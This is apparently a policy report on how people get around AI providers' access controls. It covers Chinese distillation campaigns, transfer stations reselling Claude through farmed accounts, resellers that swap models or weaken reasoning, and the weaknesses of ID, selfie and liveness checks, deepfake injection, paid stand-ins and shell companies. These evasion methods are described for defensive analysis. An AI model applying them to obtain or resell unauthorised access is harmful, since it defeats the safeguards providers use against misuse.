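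In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed government account, a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the chunks of text in which providers measure and bill usage) from American models since at least late 2024. They say the companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and used systems that switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

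The advisory's dates are somewhat unreliable, though. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. China's Ministry of Commerce first responded to the accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The ministry later called the September advisory groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run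 Global Times.

In July, AI researchers outside the government also pointed to a lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, as Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. People also disagree about how much distillation helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. There is much less doubt that the account networks exist, because many of the resellers advertise.

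### How a transfer station works

A transfer station is a reseller that forwards customers' requests to an AI provider through accounts it controls. The fullest description of the trade is *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), an investigation by an Oxford China Policy Lab researcher for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Customers change one setting so that their software sends requests to the station instead of to Anthropic. The station forwards each request from a server abroad and returns the reply. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and don't need a foreign bank card or a VPN to disguise their location.

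Most people in this trade do only one or two of the jobs involved:

- **Account suppliers** register accounts in bulk or buy them, using foreign phone numbers and payment cards from other merchants. Some recruit real people to pass identity checks. Others study Anthropic's software to learn when its detection methods change.
- **Operators** run the station. They spread requests across the accounts, retire accounts before Anthropic flags them, and collect the money.
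- **Resellers** buy access wholesale from an operator and sell it in small amounts, often on the shopping site Taobao.
- **Customers** include individual programmers, companies that use the model internally, and developers who build it into their own products.

Banning an operator achieves little under this division of labour, because the suppliers still have accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude. Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. Setting one up also takes little original engineering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined 17 such services and found that 11 used freely available software made for pooling and redistributing access to AI models.

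Bans also miss the customer who sent the request. Anthropic sees the station's account and internet address but doesn't know who the customer is. If he asks for something harmful and Anthropic bans the account, the station can move him to another one. The operator can read everything he sends, which might worry a criminal.

The same mixing of customers makes an account's history a poor guide to its user. If a provider promoted accounts after a long run of harmless requests, a busy station would quickly earn promotion from its customers' everyday programming questions. It could then sell the promoted account to someone who intends to misuse it.

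Making each account more expensive should hurt the trade more than banning operators one at a time, because suppliers would have to pass the cost on to customers. Many customers choose stations for their low prices and would leave if prices rose enough.

The best-supported parts of Qian's account are the advertisements, price rankings and public software, which anyone can check. Her description of the range of customers comes from informal conversations, and her account of suppliers recruiting people in poorer countries comes from informal conversations and desk research. A WIRED report, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, also describes accounts for sale on Taobao and Telegram and the growth of transfer stations, but it relies partly on Qian. An Anthropic spokesperson told WIRED that the company uses identity verification and other detection systems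 against unauthorised access and works to disrupt the proxy networks.

### Why resold access is so cheap

Stations usually charge one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar. At about seven yuan to the dollar, this is a discount of about 86%, within the 70–90% range that Qian and Okta both report. Chinese developers call the business model "one fish, three meals" because the operator can make money from the same customer in three ways.

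The first is to buy access for much less than the official price. New accounts often come with free credit, students and companies get discounts, and some subscribers sell usage they don't need. Operators also share subscriptions among customers. If a $200 monthly plan allowed use that would cost $2,000 at pay-per-token prices, an operator could split it among ten customers at $30 each. Each customer would get $200 worth of use at 85% off, and the operator would make $100. Some operators use accounts bought with stolen cards, which cost them almost nothing, but Qian couldn't establish how common this is.

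Okta found a small service, Poison Claude, that explained its method on its own website. It bought accounts that came with free credit on Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, and charged customers 5–15% of the official price. Amazon was giving new customers $100 in credit at the time. If Poison Claude sold that much usage at 10% of the official price, it took in $10 per account and made money as long as each account cost less than that. Reselling a $5 free credit at the same rate brings in only 50 cents, so a smaller credit justifies less effort per fake account.

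A second service, Ecomagent, told customers that its discounts came from startup credits. Such credits can be far larger. Google offers some AI startups up to $350,000, and Anthropic offers startups between $25,000 and $100,000. Ecomagent's documentation suggested that it got Claude through Google's cloud, but Okta's test of the service found no sign of this. When resellers do go through a cloud company, they may never face Anthropic's sign-up checks, because the cloud company decides who gets an account.

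Okta found 881 users at Poison Claude and fewer than 1,000 at Ecomagent, because each service had accidentally left its user numbers public. Okta describes these English-language services as much smaller than their Chinese counterparts. The numbers came from the operators' own systems, not from their advertisements, so they are better evidence than most figures in this trade. They don't measure how many accounts each service farmed.

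Okta also reported Poison Claude to Cloudflare, which helped deliver the service's website. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site, but by 16 July it had declined to act against a second domain that handled customers' requests.

Free trials attract account farmers even where no one resells Claude. At one AI video company, Okta counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses over three years. Okta doesn't report how many succeeded, and it sells the kind of sign-up protection it recommends against such attempts.

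The second way a station that resells AI access can make money is by cheating its customers. It can advertise an expensive model and answer with a cheaper one, or use more tokens than the job needs. Some of the extra usage may be accidental, because providers charge less for text they have just processed, and a station that keeps switching accounts loses that discount.

The third is selling the logs. A station can keep every request and reply that passes through it, and a record of Claude solving real programming problems would be useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers claim that stations make their real profit from the logs and keep prices low mainly to attract customers. Qian treats the systematic harvesting and sale of logs as unverified. She found several public datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin, but these could have come from somewhere else.

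If the logs do sell, the two kinds of demand become harder to separate. A laboratory could obtain Claude's answers without running any fake accounts, by buying logs of thousands of programmers' exchanges with it. Qian criticises both Anthropic and the White House for describing proxies mainly as a tool of a few laboratories, when most people who use them just want to write code.

### What customers actually receive

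Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, ran the most careful test of what these services deliver. Starting from the published code of papers at two AI conferences, they found 17 services that hid where their access came from. Researchers had used the services in 187 academic papers. Individuals who didn't clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the paper was finished.

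The team tested only three of the 17 services in depth, all popular ones, although Qian writes that it audited all 17. Between September and December 2025, it tried eight models on each of the three, for a total of 24 combinations. To check which model was answering, the team used a fingerprinting method, which sends a model chosen questions and compares its replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the check, and another three matched the right model but with unusually large deviations. Two of the services sold access to "GPT-5" that looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small model anyone can download. In a separate trial where the team knew which model was answering, the method was correct 96% of the time.

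In the most quoted result, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through the official service but only about 37% through the three resellers. Qian presents this as evidence of model swapping, but the fingerprints for that model matched on all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but limited how much it could reason before answering, which would save money and leave the fingerprint intact.

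Paying more didn't reliably get customers better service, and not every reseller offered a discount. One charged the official price for its supposed GPT-5 and about seven times the official price for another model. The audit didn't cover Claude, and the team used academic papers to find the services it audited, so we can't infer from the results how often the big Chinese stations cheat their Claude customers.

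This uncertainty makes resold access worth less to an attacker. A student who wants help with homework might not notice a weaker model, but someone who needs the strongest available model to find a software flaw probably would.

The resellers also didn't consistently loosen the safeguards. When the team used a known technique to trick Gemini-2.5-flash into answering harmful requests, its answers got a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official service and about 0.67 through the resellers. In a different test, one reseller's version of GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official version scored 0.02. Customers who buy ordinary access from a reseller get some anonymity but shouldn't expect the looser safeguards of a verified tier.

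### Special routes and verified tiers

Anthropic responded to the February campaigns partly by tightening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Qian's description of educational discounts and Okta's findings about startup credits are consistent with that assessment.

Special routes for students and startups attract account farmers because they offer benefits such as cheaper access or free credit and are meant to be easy to join. Providers want joining to be easy because most students and founders are honest and have little time for paperwork. But if a student email address or a plausible description of a startup is enough to qualify, a farmer can fake one many times. Tiered access gives farmers the same incentive, and the access they would gain is more valuable.

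Anthropic hasn't published how many fraudulent accounts came through each route or what its new checks involve. The checks didn't end account farming. The Alibaba campaign began about two months later and used about as many accounts as the three earlier campaigns combined, although those accounts may have come through other routes.

None of the disclosures and investigations above documents a farmed or resold account in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, OpenAI's Daybreak, or a verified tier for biology. The closest case is the fraudulent accounts in security research programmes that Anthropic mentioned in February, about two months before its Cyber Verification Program began. Anthropic doesn't say whether those accounts had looser safeguards or only lower prices.

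That is weak evidence that the verified tiers are safe. They are only months old, and the companies that run them are best placed to see any abuse and choose what to publish about it. The kind of resale that researchers have studied is also easy to find, because a station needs many customers and so advertises its prices and competes in public rankings.

Someone with an approved seat in Red Team Access would have good reason not to pool it among hundreds of strangers. Their requests would form a strange mix on an account that Anthropic monitors, and he could lose the seat within days. He would make more by selling it quietly to one or two buyers at a high price, and that sale would not appear in a survey of public price lists. Ordinary resale is more likely to spread through Defense Access on the Team plan, because a reseller could present his customers as staff and have them approved automatically.

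## Checking that a person is who they claim to be

Anthropic says the ID and selfie check for individuals who apply for its Defense Access typically takes under five minutes. Persona, the outside company that runs it, also checks OpenAI's users.

Most checks of this kind run in the same order. Software inspects the document, compares the selfie with the photo on it, and tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. It then looks for the name on watchlists, and the company accepts or rejects the applicant. Which step matters most depends on how the applicant is cheating:

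- A forged document usually carries the forger's own photo. His selfie matches it and he really is alive, so only the document inspection is likely to stop him.
- A synthetic identity belongs to nobody. The fraudster invents a person, or mixes real and invented details, such as a child's tax number and a made-up name. A lookup in government records might expose it, but there may be no victim to complain.
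- A stolen identity belongs to a real person who hasn't agreed to its use. If the thief has the genuine document, the inspection finds nothing wrong, and the selfie match and liveness test have to stop him.
- A paid stand-in verifies as himself and then hands the account to someone else. Every step can work perfectly and the wrong person still gets in.

### The document

The best independent evidence on the first three steps comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tested commercial systems in a series of trials called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. DHS set a limit on false acceptances for each step, and most systems exceeded it.

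| Step | Systems tested | Within the limit on false acceptances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document inspection | 7 | 2 |
| Selfie match, against impostors demographically similar to the victim | 16 | 7 |
| Liveness test in which the user follows instructions ("active") | 6 | 3 |
| Liveness test from the image alone ("passive") | 12 | 1 |

The document test used fakes supplied through a government forensic laboratory. Only one of the seven systems met every threshold, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another system rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. A third rejected over 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so a fake was at least three times as likely to pass as a real one. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), from a company that sells such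 software, reports that nearly half the systems did no better than chance. DHS didn't name the vendors, so we can't tell from the results how Persona would do.

These systems examine a picture of a card. A passport chip offers much better evidence, because it holds a photo and personal details that the issuing state has signed cryptographically. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that software can check this signature to detect any alteration. But a provider that required chips would exclude people whose only ID is an ordinary driver's licence. Anthropic accepts both passports and driver's licences, and its instructions don't mention reading a chip. It refuses mobile driver's licences, although issuers can sign those cryptographically too.

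Even a perfect inspection shows only that the document is genuine. The person holding it may not be its owner.

### The face

Matching a selfie to a document is the most reliable of the three steps. DHS tested 16 systems on 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all the department's thresholds, and five met its stricter goals. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that the median system's false matches rose elevenfold when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim.

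That can still be a low rate. If a system wrongly matches one random stranger in 10,000, an elevenfold rise means it wrongly matches about one similar stranger in 900. Someone who has lost a single passport is fairly safe at those odds. A provider is less safe, because a criminal with thousands of stolen IDs can pick an owner he resembles and then pass the liveness test with his own face.

A thief who looks nothing like the owner might hold up a photo, play a video or wear a mask. Liveness tests are meant to catch these "presentation attacks", and the best catch nearly all of them, but results vary widely between vendors. In the DHS trials, one passive system let through 1.7% of attacks and turned away fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, while one active system stopped every attack but turned away 6% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection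 effectiveness highly variable*. In an earlier DHS round with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks, the median error rate for attacks with screens and printouts was 2% and the worst system's was 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, by Ngan, Grother and Hom of the US standards institute NIST, reported a similar result for passive liveness software in 2023. The best of the 82 algorithms caught most attempts, and combining several worked better, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*. Realistic silicone masks were harder to detect. Biometric Update also reported one vendor's announcement that only three algorithms, including its own, had kept false rejections below 5% in that part of the test.

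All these tests involve something in front of a camera. In an injection attack, the attacker instead feeds generated video into the check as if it came from the camera. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) explains how this can defeat a typical check, which accepts the applicant if the face matches the document and the video shows a live person. A deepfake built from the victim's ID photo has the right face, and if it runs in real time, it can also blink or turn its head on request. A European standard for identity proofing now requires independent tests against injection, so a good score against masks and printouts is no longer enough to meet it.

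It is harder to say how often criminals succeed with deepfakes. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) saw financial institutions report more suspected deepfakes in 2023 and 2024, often involving fraudulent identity documents. Some of those suspicions may have been wrong, and banks may have started looking harder, but the reports also leave out any deepfakes that nobody suspected.

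### Watchlists and the decision

After the face checks, Persona screens OpenAI's users against sanctions lists and records of people linked to terrorism, cybercrime and financial crime, according to DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies*. The screening catches listed people who apply under their own names, which gives sanctioned people a reason to use someone else's. It also misses criminals who haven't been listed yet.

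The company then has to combine these results into a decision, and false rejections accumulate across the checks. Suppose the document inspection wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants, the selfie match 1% and the liveness test another 5%. If the errors are independent, about 10.7% of honest applicants fail at least one check. A provider can let people try again, as Anthropic does, but this also gives attackers more attempts.

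Knowing who someone is also lets the provider apply its other rules. For instance, Anthropic may ban an account after verification because its owner is under 18 or created it in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve.

### North Korean workers under American names

The best-documented cases of paid stand-ins come from employers. For years, North Korean programmers, many of them based in China or Russia, have taken remote jobs at Western companies under other people's names and sent most of their pay to the state. Sanctions prevent them from applying openly, so they rely on this identity laundering to pass employers' checks.

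In January 2023, a man in Shenyang, China, applied for a programming job in Virginia in the name of Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, who lived in Maryland. The résumé falsely gave Vong a degree and 16 years of experience. In March, Vong himself joined the video interview with the company's chief executive and showed his own driver's licence and US passport. The company hired him and put him on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency authorised him to get an identity card for access to government buildings and systems. Vong installed remote access software on his work laptop, and the man in Shenyang did the job until July. American prosecutors believe he was probably North Korean.

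Between 2021 and 2024, at least 13 companies hired Vong and paid him more than $970,000 for work that people overseas did, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. He lied about his experience and about who would do the work, but his face and both his documents were genuine, so no face matcher or deepfake detector could have caught him.

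Stricter checks on the person don't solve this. In another case, three Americans let overseas workers use their names to pass video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. Alexander Paul Travis, who was an active-duty soldier, received at least $51,397, and the other two received at least $3,450 and $4,500, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. Victim companies paid about $1.28 million in salaries.

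Other networks used stolen identities. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two US nationals in New Jersey, helped place workers at more than 100 companies under the names of at least 80 Americans. They set up shell companies to make the workers look legitimate. An overseas conspirator got into export-controlled files at a defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

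The trade continues. Japan's Ministry of Finance (2026) warned in July guidance that the workers increasingly use AI to disguise themselves. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reported new charges in October over a scheme involving about 70 companies. He also described an FBI warning that North Koreans look for Americans in financial trouble and pay them to appear on camera, verify fraudulent identities and submit fingerprints.

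Court cases show that the method works, but not how many applicants employers turned away. Still, these employers had better opportunities to notice an impostor than an AI provider would have in an identity check that lasts a few minutes. They interviewed the person, posted a laptop to his home and often worked with him for months.

The threat of punishment should deter some people. A judge sentenced Vong to 15 months in prison, and one of Travis's co-defendants, who earned at least $3,450, has to forfeit $681,926. But the threat deters only people who understand what they are agreeing to and live where American prosecutors can reach them. Someone abroad who verifies an AI account for a stranger may face very little risk.

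### Verified identities for sale

Banks have long dealt with someone similar to the paid stand-in, the money mule, who lets criminals move stolen money through his account. Recruiting mules is slow and risky. Cifas' *What are account farms and why are they important?* (2025) describes account farms as the more scalable replacement because they sell bank accounts that have already passed verification.

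Resistant AI, a company that sells fraud detection, has tested this market by buying from it. In its first purchase, it paid half the price in advance and received a working business account. The documents supplied with the account were fake, and the company named in them wasn't in the official registry, according to FinTech Global. Resistant AI's *How to catch a farmed account* (2026), which appears to describe the same purchase, reports that the selfie on file in the account showed someone else. The seller had probably passed the platform's check with better material and kept it for himself, so the purchase shows that verified accounts are for sale but not that crude forgeries can pass the check.

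A more professional seller supplied an account with real documents, a real registered business and a real person behind it. For an extra fee, that person would come back if the platform asked for another liveness check. Re-checking faces would therefore add to the buyer's costs but might not catch him. Resistant AI estimates the average price at about $300. The seller's order numbers rose from the 4000s to the 9000s in several months, which suggests thousands of sales if the numbers are genuine.

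Even an iris scan doesn't stop people from selling the ID it produces. In 2023, before Worldcoin (now World) launched its token, The Block, citing the Chinese site BlockBeats, reported that people in China were buying sign-ups from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. Worldcoin replied that sellers scanned their own eyes and the resulting World IDs went to the buyers' apps.

Worldcoin put the problem at "a few hundred instances", which would be well under 0.1% of the more than 1.7 million sign-ups it had at the time, according to Gizmodo. But the company could count only the cases it had noticed, and a seller who kept quiet would look like any other user.

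These prices aren't directly comparable, because some are what a buyer paid and others are what the lender received. But they fit the expectation from the Idena case that people charge more to lend their identity when the risk is higher. An AI provider could raise the price by making applicants liable for what happens on their accounts and warning them clearly, before they verify, of penalties such as prison.

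### What identity checks have achieved in banking

How much crime KYC prevents is hard to measure, since nobody can count the criminals who never applied. Some evidence suggests that checks influence where criminals go. The Consumer Federation of America's *Follow the Money* (2026) reports that they often look for banks with poor anti-fraud defences, including banks that have only recently moved online, and flood them with applications. Good checks may therefore protect a bank by sending criminals to other banks.

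Displacement could work better for AI companies than for banks, because a criminal has thousands of banks to choose from but only a few companies offer the strongest cyber models. If all of those companies check applicants well, he has to settle for a weaker model, but if one is careless, he will apply there.

Checks may also stop some fraud outright. The US Department of Education announced that it prevented more than $1 billion of student aid fraud in 2025, the year it also tightened identity verification (FinCEN, 2026). This is the department's own estimate of avoided losses, and it doesn't separate the effect of identity checks from that of other measures. The schemes had not stopped, since FinCEN cited the figure in a new alert about student aid fraud.

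Other evidence also makes KYC look weak. In one month, Resistant AI counted more than 150,000 offers of verified accounts in 55 Telegram channels, though many could be repeats or scams. Banks also sometimes skip checks they are supposed to do. ProPublica reports that Chase opened an account in the name of Middlesex, a truck repair business, after an unknown person applied online without identification. A man in New Jersey said he lost $133,565 in a cryptocurrency fraud that used the account, and Middlesex faced a lawsuit over it.

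This suggests that KYC raises the price of a usable account to perhaps a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, the nearly 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described would have cost about $7.5 million, which might have made distillation unattractive. A fraudster who expects to steal $133,565 won't mind paying $300. Neither will someone who needs one account with looser cyber safeguards, so the professional credentials in the upper tiers have to be the real obstacle for him.

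Banks also have help that AI companies lack. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, they must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, which can see patterns across thousands of institutions and warn all of them, as it did about deepfakes. These duties apply to financial institutions, so they don't cover Anthropic or OpenAI as providers of AI models, though both companies must obey sanctions law, like any American business. Anthropic gives "legal obligations" as one reason for verifying users but doesn't say which ones.

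AI companies share some information about attackers, but if one company catches an applicant with a forged passport, the next may not know about it. Persona could in principle recognize a face that appears in applications to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic lets Persona use verification data to improve its fraud prevention, but doesn't say whether that includes comparing applicants across clients.

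### The cost to honest users

The most realistic figures on false rejection come from *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024). Working with the US General Services Administration, the researchers had 3,991 people go through five complete commercial checks on their own phones, in their own surroundings. The best system wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. In the earlier example with 19,900 honest applicants, the best system would wrongly reject about 2,090 on the first attempt.

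Errors affect some groups more than others. One of the five systems rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than others. In the earlier DHS round, active liveness tests failed for 20% of people aged 46 and over and 9% of younger adults.

Liveness checks reject some genuine users simply because the lighting is poor. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine passive liveness systems on pictures of 634 volunteers. They estimate that a typical system would reject 1.4% of genuine users in office light and 5.4% in near darkness. One system rejected nobody in office light but 66% of people in low light on one model of phone. Anthropic sensibly advises users who fail the check to try again in better lighting.

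Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries, but not temporary paper IDs, scans or student cards. Someone who is waiting for a replacement passport and has no other ID can't start the check, so they wouldn't appear in any of these rejection rates.

Others have the right documents but don't want to hand them over. In February 2026, three security researchers published an investigation of Persona's code, alleging that the company could send customers' data directly to government agencies and keep face data for up to three years, although OpenAI had told users it would be kept for "up to a year". Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the company doesn't currently work with any federal agency, according to DL News. Outside experts found the research credible but said that much remained unclear. The code's ability to file reports doesn't prove that Persona has filed any about ChatGPT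 users.

The three researchers published under the names vmfunc, MDL and Dziurwa. Many people in security use pseudonyms, including some of the independent defenders the lower cyber tiers are meant to reach. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that some users will respond to ID checks by moving to providers that don't require them or running a model on their own machines.

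## Checking companies and other organisations

The tiers with the loosest safeguards are mostly closed to individuals, so an attacker who wants access to one needs a company. He can invent one, buy one or get hired by one.

### What a registration number proves

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, hold a bank account and sign contracts in its own name. Someone creates it by filing papers with a government register and paying a fee, often through a corporate service provider, a business that handles the paperwork for clients. A shell company has this legal identity but no staff, product or customers. Most shells are lawful, and many just hold shares in other companies. According to *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, setting up a shell usually costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days.

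Business verification normally begins by checking the company's name, address and registration number against the register. A match shows that the company exists, but anyone can read many of these registers, so an impostor can copy a real firm's details. The provider still has to establish that the applicant works there. An email address on the company's own domain helps, and Anthropic tells organisations to apply from one if they can.

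An applicant who really represents a company may still be hiding who controls it. The person who ultimately owns or controls a company is called its beneficial owner. *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (Transparency International EU, 2026) describes the two tests EU law uses to identify beneficial owners. The first is whether anyone holds 25% or more of the shares or votes, directly or through other companies. For example, someone who owns 60% of a firm that owns half of the company has a 30% stake, and so qualifies. The second is whether anyone can impose decisions on the company in some other way, even without owning shares. Banks have to apply both tests together, because five partners with 20% each would all fall below the 25% threshold.

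A nominee, the corporate version of the paid stand-in, can defeat both. He registers as the owner and director but takes instructions from someone whose name appears nowhere. The company and his passport are genuine. The only false claim is that he is in charge, and a reviewer is unlikely to have a document that disproves it.

### How easily a stranger can get a shell

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether businesses that sell shell companies check their customers' identities. In about 2010 and 2011, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted a company to limit his liability, cut his taxes and keep his business confidential, and asked what identity documents he would need. International rules require that authorities can trace a company's real owner. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant only if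 it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

Of the providers that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. Many never replied, so 8.4% of all emails in the international sample, and 9.2% in a separate American one, produced an offer without any ID check. By the same 1/s arithmetic as for repeated applications, a customer would have to write to about a dozen providers on average to get an untraceable company. If each email had an independent 8.4% chance, thirty emails would produce at least one such offer 93% of the time.

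The researchers also assigned the customer profiles at random, so they could see how much the profile itself mattered. The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. A second came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third came from a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. A fourth offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Here is how the international providers responded:

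| Customer | Offer without ID | Some ID required | Certified ID required | Refusal | No reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Offers a premium | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

The terrorism profile got fewer offers, but the corruption profile was as likely as the baseline to get a company without showing ID, and providers asked it for certified documents less often. Caution could explain some of the non-replies, so the researchers sent a harmless inquiry to the providers that had never answered, and more than 90% ignored that too.

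Telling providers about the international rule made little difference. In the American sample, mentioning that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure cut offers without ID from 11.1% to 7.6%, so naming a familiar enforcer seems to have had some effect.

A customer seeking a company without ID needed about 25 approaches in tax havens but only about 8 in the rich countries of the OECD, the reverse of what most people would guess. A companion study of 1,639 firms, *Anonymous shell companies* by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found OECD firms less compliant than those in developing countries. Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the worst American states, while no provider in the Cayman Islands offered a company without ID. On this evidence, a reviewer at an AI company would have more reason to worry about a Delaware address than a Cayman one.

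The researchers never bought a company, so some providers might have asked for documents later, at payment. They also found the providers through Google searches, so their sample of the industry wasn't random.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round from 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails. Offers without ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The pool of providers had changed, and the researchers warn against reading much into such small differences. Still, a decade of stricter rules had produced no visible improvement. The main reform of that decade was the public ownership register, but entries in the new registers didn't require proof, and the British one listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

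### Ownership registers in 2026

The United States has since stopped collecting this information from its own companies. In *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), the U.S. Treasury announced a final rule that permanently exempts American companies and citizens, and promised to delete what they had already filed. According to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026), the rule took effect on 14 August. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners. The Treasury argues that the change relieves millions of law-abiding business owners without harming national security.

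This matters even for the strictest AI tier. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government, but the government can no longer look up an American applicant's owners in a current federal register. It would have to use tax files, intelligence or some other source.

The European Union still collects the information but has narrowed who can see it. It opened the registers to the general public in 2018, but its Court of Justice struck that down in 2022 as a violation of privacy. Under a directive adopted in 2024, outsiders must show a "legitimate interest". Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer requests within 12 working days, which they can extend once by another 12. A successful applicant can see an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake, along with the company's ownership history.

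In September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the 27 member states for missing deadlines on register access or failing to report what they had done. Abbott Pugh (2026) found in *Two months on* that when the two-month response period ended, some had passed a law but had no working access route, and others had only a bill or a draft.

Banks can consult these registers as part of their customer checks. AI companies don't have banks' legal duties, so they would probably have to apply for access like other outsiders. According to the directive's text on Lawplayer, a business about to deal with a company has a legitimate interest if it wants to avoid a link to money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing. An AI company could argue that hacking for ransom is one of those crimes, but it would be harder to argue this for espionage on behalf of a government.

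Ownership registers may deter some people even when nobody checks the entries. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that in 2020, the year after Luxembourg opened its register, more companies disappeared from the books than appeared on them, for the first time in the country's history. The timing doesn't show that the register was the cause, but it is consistent with some owners choosing to close a company rather than be named. An AI provider could get a little of the same effect by requiring applicants to name their owners and warning them of the penalties for lying. Anthropic's published list of what to prepare for verification doesn't mention owners, though Anthropic may ask about them during the process.

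### Invented companies and radioactive material

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress, ran the closest real test of whether a fake organisation can get approved for something dangerous. Hospitals and construction companies use small amounts of radioactive material in their equipment, but a terrorist could spread it with explosives in a "dirty bomb", so buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that licenses on its own authority. GAO investigators tested this system three times with companies that didn't exist.

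| Test | What the investigators tried | Result | Main fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006–07 | Two licence applications from companies with no premises | One licence, one application withdrawn | Guidance on when to visit applicants |
| 2015–16 | Three licence applications from companies with empty rented premises | One licence, two failures | Compulsory visits to unknown applicants |
| 2020–22 | Orders from sellers with forged licences | Two purchases, one order stopped | A rule requiring sellers to check licences, which failed |

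Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) described the first test to the Senate in *Nuclear Security*. The investigators registered two companies in autumn 2006 and applied for licences the following February, using information from the NRC's website. One investigator also took a training course for radiation safety officers. An NRC examiner phoned to ask for corrections, including a promise that the company would return its machines to its office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators promised anyway and had the licence about four weeks after applying. The NRC's guidance suggested that examiners search for the company online and check its registration, but they could skip those steps if nothing seemed suspicious.

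The other application went to a state whose examiners always visited the premises. When the examiner mentioned this, the investigators withdrew.

They then altered the genuine licence to remove its limit on quantity and sent copies to two suppliers. Both offered to sell, and one offered a volume discount. One supplier's representative said his company didn't check licences with the NRC.

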